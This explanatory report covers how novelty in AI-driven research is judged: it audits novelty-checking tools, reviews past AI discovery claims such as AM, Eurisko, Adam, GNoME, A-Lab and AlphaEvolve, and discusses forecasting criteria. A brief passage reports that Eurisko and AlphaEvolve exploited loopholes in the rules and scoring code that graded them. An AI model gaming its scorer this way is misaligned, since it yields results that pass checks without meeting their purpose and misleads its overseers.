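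AI judges may also respond to a paper's own claims of novelty. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched 99,245 abstracts from a UK research assessment for 282 three-word phrases that claim novelty. ChatGPT gave abstracts with such a phrase higher average scores. In 30 of 34 subject areas, the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. These papers may be more novel, so this does not prove that the phrases raised the scores.

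An early version of Arleo's novelty indicator rated a made-up paper, with invented units and no data, as "Moderately Novel", at 0.70 on a scale up to 1. The score fell to 0.40 after Arleo added a check for evidence and testable claims. An evaluator who checks correctness first avoids overrating papers like this one.

### Rejecting copies without rejecting new ideas

A research system that checks whether its own ideas are new needs to reject those already published and keep the rest. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, released in October 2026, audits seven existing checks on both tasks and introduces another, ClaimNov.

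The published ideas came from 95 machine-learning papers that first appeared after March 2026, so the judge model could not have seen them in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each paper as four proposals disguised to look new. The lightest disguise only changed "we did" to "we will". The heaviest started from a different theory, removed the method's name and blurred the numbers. Each check received a disguised proposal and a *pool* of up to 20 papers that included the original. The researchers then removed the original and ran the check again, which should have accepted the proposal because no remaining paper contained the idea.

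For the new ideas, Sonnet wrote 3,000 follow-ups to 30 recent papers. Another Claude model selected the follow-ups that had at least one contribution researchers published after March 2026 and no contributions already in the earlier papers. The audit used 400 of these.

| Check | Disguises rejected, of 380 | Rejected with the original removed, of 380 | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
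| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

The check from Si and colleagues' idea generator has a perfect score in the first column, but it is almost useless because it rejects nearly everything. It rejects an idea if any one of the five closest papers seems to tackle the same problem in the same way. ARC, by contrast, caught only the lightest disguises because it compares keywords. ScholarEval rejected nothing at the pass mark the auditors chose, although it would have caught most of the disguises with a better one.

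ClaimNov and CoI-Agent both did well. ClaimNov's results look slightly better, but the difference was not statistically clear once the auditors allowed for many proposals sharing a source. ClaimNov has a clearer advantage on ideas that are partly old, which matters because a check that rejects an idea for containing one known part would throw away a lot of good research. When the researchers added one published contribution to each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov kept 91 of them and CoI-Agent kept 76.

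### ClaimNov's coverage formula

ClaimNov splits a proposal into between one and four claims, each about a problem, a method, a result or a resource such as a dataset. It finds the closest earlier claims of the same type, and a small language model rates how fully each one covers the new claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (completely). ClaimNov converts each level to a number between 0 and 1:

*e* = (level − 1)/4.

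It then puts the numbers in order, largest first, and calculates the claim's coverage, *a*, giving each number half the weight of the one before:

*a* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …).

The claim's novelty is 1 − *a*.

Suppose a proposal claims a method for landing a drone on a moving boat, and ClaimNov finds three earlier claims with levels 5, 3 and 1. These become 1, 0.5 and 0, so the coverage is

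(1 + 0.25 + 0)/1.75 ≈ 0.71,

and the novelty is about 0.29. A plain average would have put the coverage at 0.5, but the formula gives more weight to the best match.

ClaimNov may still give too little weight to a single earlier paper that describes the whole method. It normally looks for at least ten matches. If one paper describes the drone method completely and the other nine are unrelated, the coverage is only about 0.50, so the method would count as half new even though someone has already published all of it. Under patent law's first step, that one document would be enough to reject the claim.

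ClaimNov scores a whole proposal by taking a weighted average across its claims. A problem has a weight of 0.4, a result 0.3, a method 0.2 and a resource 0.1. The researchers chose these weights for AI research and expect other fields to need different ones. They found no good pass mark for the combined score, so a stronger model reads the full list of claims and matches and makes the final decision. In one example, a disguised copy scored 0.52 for novelty, but the stronger model rejected it because a single paper strongly covered three of its four claims.

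The list is more useful than the score. When the same final judge read the eight closest abstracts instead of the score, it rejected 11.8% of later-published ideas, up from 1.5%.

### Where the audit flatters ClaimNov

In the audit's human checks, annotators read 45 of the later-published ideas, some chosen because they were doubtful, and judged that 17 had already appeared in an earlier paper in the pool. ClaimNov had accepted all 17 as new. After correcting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that only about 60% of the 400 ideas were new, so ClaimNov's 1.5% rejection rate is low partly because it was too lenient.

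Ideas that a model repeats on its own are also a harder test than deliberately disguised copies. An AI labeller matched 407 of Sonnet's ideas to an earlier paper that seemed to contain them. ClaimNov rejected only 18% of these, while the same judge reading the closest abstracts rejected 55%. The labels are unreliable, since annotators agreed with only 9 of the 15 they checked. But on those nine, a version of ClaimNov rejected one idea and the judge with abstracts rejected seven. ClaimNov may miss natural repetitions because they can share a paper's main idea but differ in the details, whereas a disguised copy reproduces every part of its source.

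A rejection from ClaimNov gives an evaluator good reason to read the paper it names, but an acceptance is weak evidence that an idea is new.

The pools were also much smaller than any real literature. When the researchers enlarged some of them from 20 papers to about 200, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 heaviest disguises, down from 35. All the papers were about AI. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the disguises and the new ideas and also judged them, and models can favour their own writing. Two judges from other developers caught fewer disguises, but the list of claims still reduced their false alarms.

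### Citation and text scores

Older measures of novelty use a paper's references. Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced one of these, *atypical combinations*, in 2013. For each pair of journals that a paper cites, it compares how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance. A dentistry journal and a bridge engineering journal would be an unusual pair. The score is available on publication day, but it depends on honest and complete references. Several AI solutions in First Proof borrowed from papers they did not cite, and such omissions would distort the score.

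*Disruption* uses later citations instead. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only its references. Then

*D* = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*).

If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 60 cite only its references, *D* is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. A score near 1 means later authors treat the paper as a new starting point. The score takes years to measure and reflects a paper's influence more than its novelty.

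*Semantic distance* compares the papers' text. A model converts each paper into a list of numbers so that papers with similar meanings are close together. The simplest score is the distance to the nearest earlier paper. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) instead compares how crowded the area around a paper is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this density score reached 0.820 in computer science and 0.765 in biomedicine, on test sets built without expert labels. Arleo points out that a paper can also be far from the others just because it uses odd jargon.

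There are many such indicators, but Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators*, argue that convenience has largely shaped them and that the evidence for them is weak. Liu and Zhai offer a way to test them without asking anyone how novel a paper is. They change the literature around a paper and check that its score moves in the right direction, following three rules:

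- *Redundancy*: the score should fall as the literature covers more of the paper.
- *Relevance*: it should rise as the literature becomes less related to the paper.
- *Time*: it should fall when the comparison uses more recent literature.

The table shows how often the scores from four of the ten systems tested moved in the right direction. A score that moved at random would be right about half the time, and one that didn't move counts as wrong.

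| Change to the literature | Nearest paper | Density | NovaScore | AI Scientist judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100% | 99% | 73% | 70% |
| Add a paraphrase | 99% | 97% | 49% | 73% |
| Scatter a quarter of the paper's claims among other papers | 66% | 53% | 43% | 50% |
| Use papers from a distant field | 100% | 99% | 46% | 89% |
| Replace the newest earlier papers with later ones | 42% | 36% | 31% | 40% |

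The two distance scores, which take little compute, found copies and paraphrases better than the AI systems did. They did much worse when the old ideas were spread across several papers, which is closer to what a real evaluator faces. No system reliably gave a paper a lower score when comparing it with work published after it than when comparing it with the newest work before it. Failing a simple test is good evidence that a score doesn't measure novelty, though passing all the tests would not prove that it does.

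Liu and Zhai also collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had named an earlier paper that undermined a submission's novelty. Adding that paper to the pool lowered the nearest-paper score just 25% of the time, because the score changes only when the added paper is closer than all the others. The paper the reviewer named was typically the eighth closest to the submission. A person who read the 20 closest papers would have found it in more than half the cases.

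### Which judge to use for which step

A text-distance search can produce a reading list for the manual search with little effort, provided that someone reads well beyond the first result. An AI judge can then compare the claim with each paper on the list separately. It should cite the document and passage that cover the claim so that a person can check them. The evaluator should set the prompt in advance, try a few other wordings, and not use the verdict if it changes between them.

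Experts should see the closest earlier document and judge how far the contribution goes beyond it. They should give their reasons separately from their opinion of the work's quality. It is worth getting two or three independent opinions, because annotators often disagreed on even a narrow comparison. Disruption and other citation measures are best used only for judging influence, years later.

Systems that filter thousands of their own ideas will misjudge some of them. If testing an idea costs a few dollars of computing, a lenient check like ClaimNov makes sense, because discarding a good idea is worse than testing one that isn't new. Before a six-month laboratory experiment, a stricter check followed by expert review is better.

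Publishing a score also gives people an incentive to write papers that score well. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, is considering adding a novelty score based on the Jülich team's method. Demes notes that publishing the full method would make the score easier both to check and to game. The team has so far validated the score only on journal articles, so it is not known how well it would work on a 17-million-line proof.

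None of these judges has been shown to distinguish a new category from a new instance of an existing one. The ratings that Sussex and RAND Europe collected put new theories and new datasets on the same scale. In the audit, an idea counted as new if researchers published part of it within months, which favours the next obvious step over a concept that a field takes decades to accept. Distance scores can't make the distinction either. They may be high for a routine result on a little-studied topic and low for a paper that introduces a new concept in the same vocabulary as related papers.

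RINoBench comes closest, because its top level includes ideas that might open new research directions. But reviewers gave those scores before anyone knew whether the ideas would do so, and GPT-5 didn't correctly identify any of the 34 top-level ideas in the test. A better dataset would use papers old enough for specialists to know which ones forced their field to add a concept. It would pair each of those with an equally admired paper from the same year that fitted the existing concepts. The AI judges would have to be trained only on text from before the papers appeared, since any current model's training data already includes information about which ideas succeeded.

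## How earlier claims of AI discovery have held up

Most of the AI discoveries of 2026 are too recent for anyone to know how they will be judged in ten years. But people have credited computer programs with discoveries since the 1970s, and researchers have had time to check the older claims.

### How to run a retrospective assessment

A retrospective assessment takes claims from a chosen period and records what became of each. The evaluator first lists the claims in their original wording, without looking up what happened later. Someone who already knows the outcomes will tend to pick memorable cases and misremember how cautious the claims were. Each claim in an announcement needs its own entry.

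The list should include attempts that failed, since a success rate means nothing without them. The evaluator also fixes a follow-up date, such as three years after each claim. Otherwise recent claims look better just because critics have had less time to examine them. At that date, each claim gets one of four verdicts:

- *Stands*: the result is correct, and nobody has found an earlier version.
- *Anticipated*: the result is correct, but somebody had already published it.
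- *Wrong*: the evidence does not support the claim.
- *Trivial*: the claim is literally true, but not in the sense that made it interesting.

The evaluator records separately whether other researchers have *taken up* the result, because an anticipated result can still be useful.

### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM at Stanford in the mid-1970s. It started with basic concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for inventing new concepts and deciding which were interesting. AM arrived at numbers, primes and Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. All were centuries old, so the notable claim was that a program had reached them by itself.

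AM's best candidate for something new was a set of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. *Maximally-Divisible Numbers* (1976), an appendix to Lenat's thesis, carefully separates who did what. AM defined the set, found several members, broke them into primes and noticed a rough pattern in the exponents. It had no concept of logarithms, so it could go no further. Lenat, with help from Randall Davis, then worked out a formula for the pattern. If the smallest number with a given number of divisors contains the prime *p* raised to the power *a*, then (*a* + 1) log *p* is roughly the same for every prime in it. Larger primes therefore get smaller exponents, as in

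735,134,400 = 2⁶ × 3³ × 5² × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17,

the smallest number with at least 1,344 divisors.

Lenat then learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published the same set in 1915, with a very similar formula. A further rule for finding members of the set by rounding the ideal exponents still seemed new. Lenat named it "AM's conjecture", although AM could not have stated it.

People also supplied some of the meaning of AM's rediscoveries. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes how AM arrived at numbers. AM had a test for whether two lists were equal, which it loosened into a test for whether they were the same length. It then replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so that all lists of three items became the same list, T T T. Lenat saw that these lists behaved like numbers and named them "Numbers".

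Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, objected that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, gave a new explanation of its success in the same journal issue. Lenat had first credited the heuristics, but now emphasised how AM stored its concepts. Each concept was a short piece of code in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. A small random change to the code therefore often produced another sensible mathematical concept, whereas in most other fields such changes produced nonsense.

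By 1987 Lenat had a third explanation, that such programs were limited by their lack of common knowledge about the world. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of the three. He proposed a fourth, that AM's ways of building concepts led to so many interesting ones that even a blind search would have found them. As early evidence, he cited a program by Weimin Shen that rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by brute force.

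Outsiders could not settle the matter for decades because they did not have the code. White_Flame (2023) reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* finding both programs in a Stanford archive after Lenat's death. Another enthusiast has since run Eurisko with almost no changes, so researchers can now do some of the experiments that Dietterich wanted.

Eurisko, AM's successor, could also invent heuristics. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) concedes that AM did badly at making discoveries new to mankind but argues that Eurisko did better. Its most famous success was in a war game where players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Eurisko won the 1981 US tournament with 96 ships, 75 of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, while most players brought about 20 large ships. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won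 again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

Lenat gave Eurisko only 40% of the credit for the first win, because he had checked its work about every 12 hours and thrown out bad heuristics. He also admitted that it had mostly found loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Eurisko did win the tournaments, but these tricks are trivial as discoveries about naval design.

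### Adam

The robot Adam looked for the genes that encode "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believed yeast had but could not match to a gene. It searched yeast's DNA for genes similar to those that encode the enzyme in other organisms. It then grew yeast lacking a candidate gene, with and without certain nutrients, and checked whether the strain grew as expected if that gene encoded the enzyme.

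Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its growth experiments supported 18 of them. Five of those 18 were already in the literature and another was probably wrong, which left the 12 new findings that its creators announced in 2009. One of the two hypotheses that failed the growth test was also already in the literature. Adam had treated these six as open questions because its database was incomplete.

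*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) explains the probable mistake in Adam's hypothesis that a certain gene makes the enzyme glutaminase. The gene helps regulate the cell's metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern, but Adam's model of yeast did not include that kind of regulation. The gene may do both jobs, so the hypothesis could still be right.

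The team also tested three of Adam's conclusions by hand, using purified proteins, and confirmed all three. One concerned a gene whose function was already known, so only two of the 12 new findings had this more direct support.

The main objection came from the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams, who argued in a letter to *Science* that machines might contribute to normal science but saw no way for them to produce a scientific revolution. The team had already called the knowledge Adam produced modest but not trivial, and Byrne, Liakata and colleagues replied to the letter in *Make way for robot scientists* (2009). The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because the letter was about new categories and Adam had produced new instances.

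Adam's claim has held up well. *YER152C*, an entry in the yeast genome database SGD-Wiki, now lists the function Adam proposed for one of the directly tested genes, though the entry alone doesn't show that Adam's work was the reason. King's claim that Adam was first applies to discoveries made through physical experiments, which earlier programs such as AM had not run.

### GNoME and the A-Lab

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a neural network system that predicts the stability of crystals, had found 2.2 million new ones. About 381,000 were stable enough to be promising, compared with about 48,000 stable crystals known before. The company described this as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Experimenters had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is good evidence that the predictions can be right but also means that people had reached those 736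 without GNoME.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the list in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and also useful. Many closely resembled known compounds, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. They also proposed replacing the word "materials" with "compounds", because to them "materials" implies some demonstrated use. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by all the paper's claims and pointed to the structures that laboratories had made.

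Cheetham and Seshadri acknowledged that finding no striking discoveries in a sample doesn't show that the whole list has none. If a random sample of *n* entries contains no clear discovery, the share of discoveries in the full list could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If a sample of 300 contained none, the full list could still contain as many as about 3,800. GNoME's list is best described as a very large set of candidates, most of which nobody has tested.

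The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, announced on the same day, was supposed to speed up the testing. Its software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. The team reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

A group led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London re-examined the published data. They counted 43 products and concluded that none was a new material. Some of the X-ray patterns fitted the claimed compound badly or fitted a different one better, and a few of the compounds were already known.

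The most common problem, which affected about two thirds of the products, was disorder. The computer predictions put each kind of atom in fixed positions, but in a real crystal, two similar metals often share the same positions at random. A predicted ordered crystal may therefore be missing from every database even though its disordered version has been listed for years. The two have similar X-ray patterns, except that the ordered crystal should produce some extra, often weak, peaks. The critics found no convincing evidence of order in these products, so the A-Lab had probably made the known disordered versions.

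Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better than the software had. He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This defence has some merit, because the robots did plan and carry out dozens of syntheses. But the paper also claimed that the products were new, and that claim has not held up.

GNoME's predictions and the A-Lab's targets both did not account for disorder, so the X-ray software may have compared each product with the wrong predicted structure. A successful synthesis was therefore weaker confirmation than it appeared.

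### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to write programs, scores them and keeps improving the best. Quanta Magazine reports that Terence Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the four, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said an expert could probably have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two for each.

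These numbers are more informative than most because they include the failures. The 23 improvements are new instances if the team knew the real record in each case, and the 36 matches are rediscoveries at best.

AlphaEvolve's best-known claim caused an argument about earlier work. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix whose entries are smaller matrices, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Google DeepMind called this the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method in this setting.

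Readers soon pointed out that Shmuel Winograd had published a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, and that Abraham Waksman had reduced the number to 46 in 1970. Winograd's method uses the identity

*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂.

The last two products each depend on only one of the matrices, so the method can calculate them once and reuse them. For 4-by-4 matrices, the first product takes 32 multiplications and the two reusable ones take 16 in total.

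The identity works only if *x*₂*y*₂ equals *y*₂*x*₂. That is true of numbers but not, in general, of matrices, so Winograd's method does not work on a matrix whose entries are themselves matrices. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods do not have this limitation, so they can handle larger matrices by splitting them into blocks. Google DeepMind's paper makes this distinction in a footnote.

The claim therefore stands in its narrow form, but it would be false to call this the first method with fewer than 49 multiplications. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic found a version that does not need complex numbers. Used repeatedly on very large matrices, the method improves only slightly on Strassen's, with an exponent of about 2.79 instead of 2.81, and theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37. In November, OpenAI proved that the best possible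 exponent is 9/4, which is even further below AlphaEvolve's.

### The outcomes

AlphaEvolve's claims have had only about 18 months of scrutiny, so their verdicts are provisional.

| Claim | Verdict in December 2026 | Deciding evidence | Taken up by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM: maximally divisible numbers | Anticipated | Ramanujan's 1915 paper | The approach, by later discovery programs |
| Eurisko: winning fleets | Stands as a win, trivial as naval design | The designs relied on loopholes | No, and the organisers closed the loopholes |
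| Adam: 12 gene functions | Mostly stands | Growth tests for all 12, direct tests for two | The approach, by later robot laboratories |
| GNoME: 381,000 stable crystals | Mostly undecided | 736 independent matches, no striking find in a sample | Yes, as a list of candidates |
| A-Lab: 41 new compounds | Wrong or anticipated | Re-analysis of the X-ray data | Unclear |
| AlphaEvolve: 23 improved records | Stands | The team compared each with the best known result | Unclear |
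| AlphaEvolve: 48 multiplications | Stands in its narrow form | The older methods do not work on blocks | Yes, within weeks |

### Why claims lose standing

*Missed literature* is the simplest cause. It affected AM, six of Adam's hypotheses, and the Erdős problems that already had solutions. Checking one good database is not enough. In 1999 Simon Colton announced that a program called HR had invented the numbers divisible by their number of divisors, such as 12, which has six divisors. The standard online encyclopedia of number sequences did not contain them. Within six weeks, two mathematicians wrote to say they had defined the same numbers in a 1990 paper.

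Loose definitions of "new" caused the most trouble in materials science. The GNoME team called its crystals new because they were missing from the databases it used. Most chemists expect more from a new material, and a reader who hears "800 years' worth of knowledge" expects even more. The argument over AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications would have been much shorter if every announcement had said that the method also works when the matrix entries are themselves blocks.

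The A-Lab's main weakness was its unverified samples. It relied on automated analysis of its X-ray data, whereas Adam's team purified proteins and tested some of its conclusions by a different method. Independent checks of even ten compounds would probably have revealed the problem before publication.

Any program rewarded for a score may exploit a trivial reading of the problem. Eurisko exploited the rules for counting a crew. More than forty years later, Tao reported that AlphaEvolve was also very good at finding loopholes in the code that scored its answers, such as a tolerance meant for rounding errors. Someone who understands the problem's purpose has to check the winning answer, because a program can miss that purpose and still score well.

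In nearly all these cases, critics used information that was available when the claim appeared. Ramanujan's paper was 61 years old when Lenat finished his thesis, and the A-Lab's critics worked from the team's own data. Evaluators could therefore have caught most of the errors at the time.

### Claims that gained standing

A result's reputation usually takes longer to improve, because other people have to find a use for the result or understand it better. The reputation of the unit distance disproof improved unusually fast when mathematicians reused its method within a week.

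One of AlphaEvolve's later results became more interesting once people understood it. According to Quanta Magazine, in October 2025 Jordan Ellenberg and colleagues used the system to study ways of rearranging a set of items, looking for examples that scored highly on a certain measure of complexity. Overnight, AlphaEvolve produced a program of about 50 lines. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of items was a power of two, such as 16. By studying the short version, the mathematicians found that the examples formed enormous cubes in many dimensions. They had not asked the system for cubes, and Geordie Williamson, one of the group, said the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose".

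As with AM's lists of Ts, the program produced the objects and people recognised what they were. An evaluator who looked only at the overnight score would have recorded a small numerical success. The mathematicians' January 2026 paper reports a new structure, which is a much larger contribution, though they deserve part of the credit for it.

### What famous cases cannot show

The table cannot show how often AI discoveries hold up, because it covers programs people remember for being first, for very large claims or for causing an argument. Critics examine famous claims more closely, so a weak claim is more likely to be discredited if it is famous. But successes are also more likely to become famous. Eurisko would be much less famous if it had lost in the first round, and, as Tao warned, people rarely report failures. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger.

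Estimating how often published claims hold up requires a random sample from a complete list of them. OpenAI's October release could serve as that list. An evaluator could randomly draw 50 of its 372 problem families now, write down exactly what the company claimed about each, and check them all in October 2029. If 40 of the claims still stood, the share for the whole release would probably be between 67% and 89%. To learn how often the system succeeds, the evaluator would also need OpenAI's list of the problems the system tried and failed to solve.

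## Writing forecasts that depend on novelty

People could agree on every fact in 2030 and still disagree about whether the forecast "AI will make a genuinely new discovery by 2030" had come true. Forecasting sites try to prevent this by attaching *resolution criteria*, the rules for deciding the answer, to each question. The quality of a forecast about novelty depends on these rules.

### A named problem or an open class

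A forecasting question about one famous problem is the easiest to settle, because mathematicians agree on the problem's statement and are unlikely to have overlooked an earlier solution. But the answer is weak evidence of whether the solution needed a new idea.

An open class, such as "any important conjecture", is closer to what people usually mean, but gives the judges many more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an AI company releases 372 results, none of which really qualifies, and the judges wrongly accept 1% of unqualified claims. The chance that they accept at least one is

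1 − 0.99³⁷² ≈ 98%.

A fixed list of problems is a good compromise. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems that Thomas Bloom chose from the 652 then open on his site because they seemed especially difficult and interesting. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours to produce a Lean proof. In the first runs, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 as solved, counting solutions from anyone. Anyone writing a forecast about this list therefore has to specify whether only the official runs count.

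### Judges and prior art

*Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, has an explicit novelty test: an article about the discovery must highlight how it differs from earlier approaches and why that mattered. This test is sensible, but an enthusiastic journalist could write such an article about almost any result. Independent specialists who have to name the closest earlier work would be much better judges.

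Other questions rely on the Clay Mathematics Institute. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that the institute has officially accepted. The institute judges correctness reliably but slowly, since its rules require a two-year wait after publication. It has also not decided who would receive the Riemann prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules predate AI, according to *Math* from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

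The criteria should set a cut-off date for prior art and say whether the theorem or the method has to be new. They should also include the word "first". In the comments on *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, someone asked whether the AI could browse the web. The question's author allowed it, reasoning that an unsolved problem has no proof online to find. That reasoning holds only until somebody publishes a proof, after which an AI could "write the proof" by copying it.

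### Autonomy and survival

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is a forecasting question about the Millennium problems. "Operating independently" could rule out all human hints or only those that supply the key idea. DeepMind's autonomy letters would be clearer, especially if the criteria also specified who assigns them and what records the developer must provide.

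A byline is easier to check, but it doesn't measure how much an AI system contributed. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* concerns the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, so the answer depends heavily on the journal's authorship rules. Policies also differ between AI companies. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic lists Claude as an author, OpenAI lists the company, and Google DeepMind still lists people.

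The criteria also need a survival period, because early checks miss errors. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones within four days of OpenAI's October release. Earlier versions of a result can take much longer to find. As an illustration, if half of those still hidden were found every six months, a one-year wait would catch 75% of them and a two-year wait about 94%. A year seems a reasonable minimum for mathematics, and biology needs longer.

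Someone may find earlier work after the question resolves. The simplest rule is to keep the forecasters' scores and publish a correction beside the answer. If the question could be reopened, no score would ever be final. Without the correction, the published answer would continue to present the contribution as new.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, according to a list of related questions beside *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Mowshowitz shows a Metaculus forecast that was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and near 2035 just before the proof appeared on 20 November. He adds that many forecasters rarely update their numbers, so they probably expected a somewhat earlier date, though nowhere near 2026.

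The forecasters badly misjudged the date, but their question at least had an answer. Other wordings about the same proof do much worse:

| Wording | Answer on 5 December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does a Lean-verified proof exist? | Yes | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it |
| Has a prestigious journal published a proof? | Not yet | Review has barely begun |
| Did an AI prove it while operating independently? | No, on most readings | Alpöge guided the search |
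| Was it the first Millennium problem that AI solved? | Disputed | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came earlier, but staff steered the agents |
| Does the proof contain a new category? | Unresolved | Specialists have not yet digested it |

*Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, another Manifold question, rightly offers separate answers for people alone, an AI, a collaboration and no proof. Before the proof, the market gave 20% to a collaboration and 3% to an AI. But the question wrongly requires the proof to appear in a prestigious journal. If no such journal publishes it in time, a literal reading would favour "No proof", even though mathematicians know that the theorem is true.

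Being asked a question can also be evidence about its answer. Mowshowitz describes someone asking Claude how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05%, and later realised that its biggest mistake had been to ignore the possibility that the person was asking because the effort had already succeeded.

### Rating problems before anyone solves them

A judge who knows that an AI solved a problem may start to think the problem was easy. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, that guards against this by having mathematicians rate each problem's importance while it is still open. A program called a verifier checks proposed solutions. The four ratings, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines, are these:

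| Rating | What it means | Example from the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it | A graph that improves a bound on a Ramsey number |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical work were this good | Surfaces of a certain kind with as many singular points as one likes |
| Major advance | The typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | A polynomial whose solutions have the symmetry group M23 |
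| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area would want to know | An algorithm that recognises knots that a single crossing change can undo |

The benchmark began with 14 problems and had grown to 50 by 31 July 2026, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI had solved three. On 12 August, Epoch AI provisionally counted a fourth as solved, after a team of three people and Claude found a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The Decoder reported the same month that AI had not solved any problem in the top two categories.

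That count of zero depends on how Epoch AI assigns credit. A team of people using AI had found the M23 polynomial, a "major advance". One member said, "The boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear." On 11 August Epoch AI credited the result to people, because it credited AI only when the core ideas came unambiguously from AI. On 16 September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that probably would not have been solved without AI, and it relabelled several. It suggests counting problems with this label as AI solutions if an analysis has to choose between human and AI. If M23 is one of the relabelled problems, this raises the number of major advances by AI from zero to one, although the mathematics is the same.

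Forecasters who use the benchmark should therefore specify a dated copy of both the list and the credit rules. They should also not expect a perfect score, because Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems (5 to 20 of the 50) have no solution that the verifiers could accept.

The ratings set each problem's importance in advance, but not whether its solution will be new. Epoch AI says that only an analysis of the solutions will show which problems needed new theory. Bloom, who is on the editorial board, suggests asking afterwards whether the methods are new, whether they solve other problems, and whether they change how people understand an area. The verifiers also limit what the benchmark can include, so the year's most famous result could not have scored a point. Another board member, Dan Romik, points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would fit the format but a proof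 would not.

Another way to define a problem's importance is by how often papers mention it. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranks open problems by mentions in titles and abstracts. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. This kind of ranking covers proofs as well as constructions, and the abstracts it relies on are hard to change once published. But it measures attention, which may reflect fashion more than depth.

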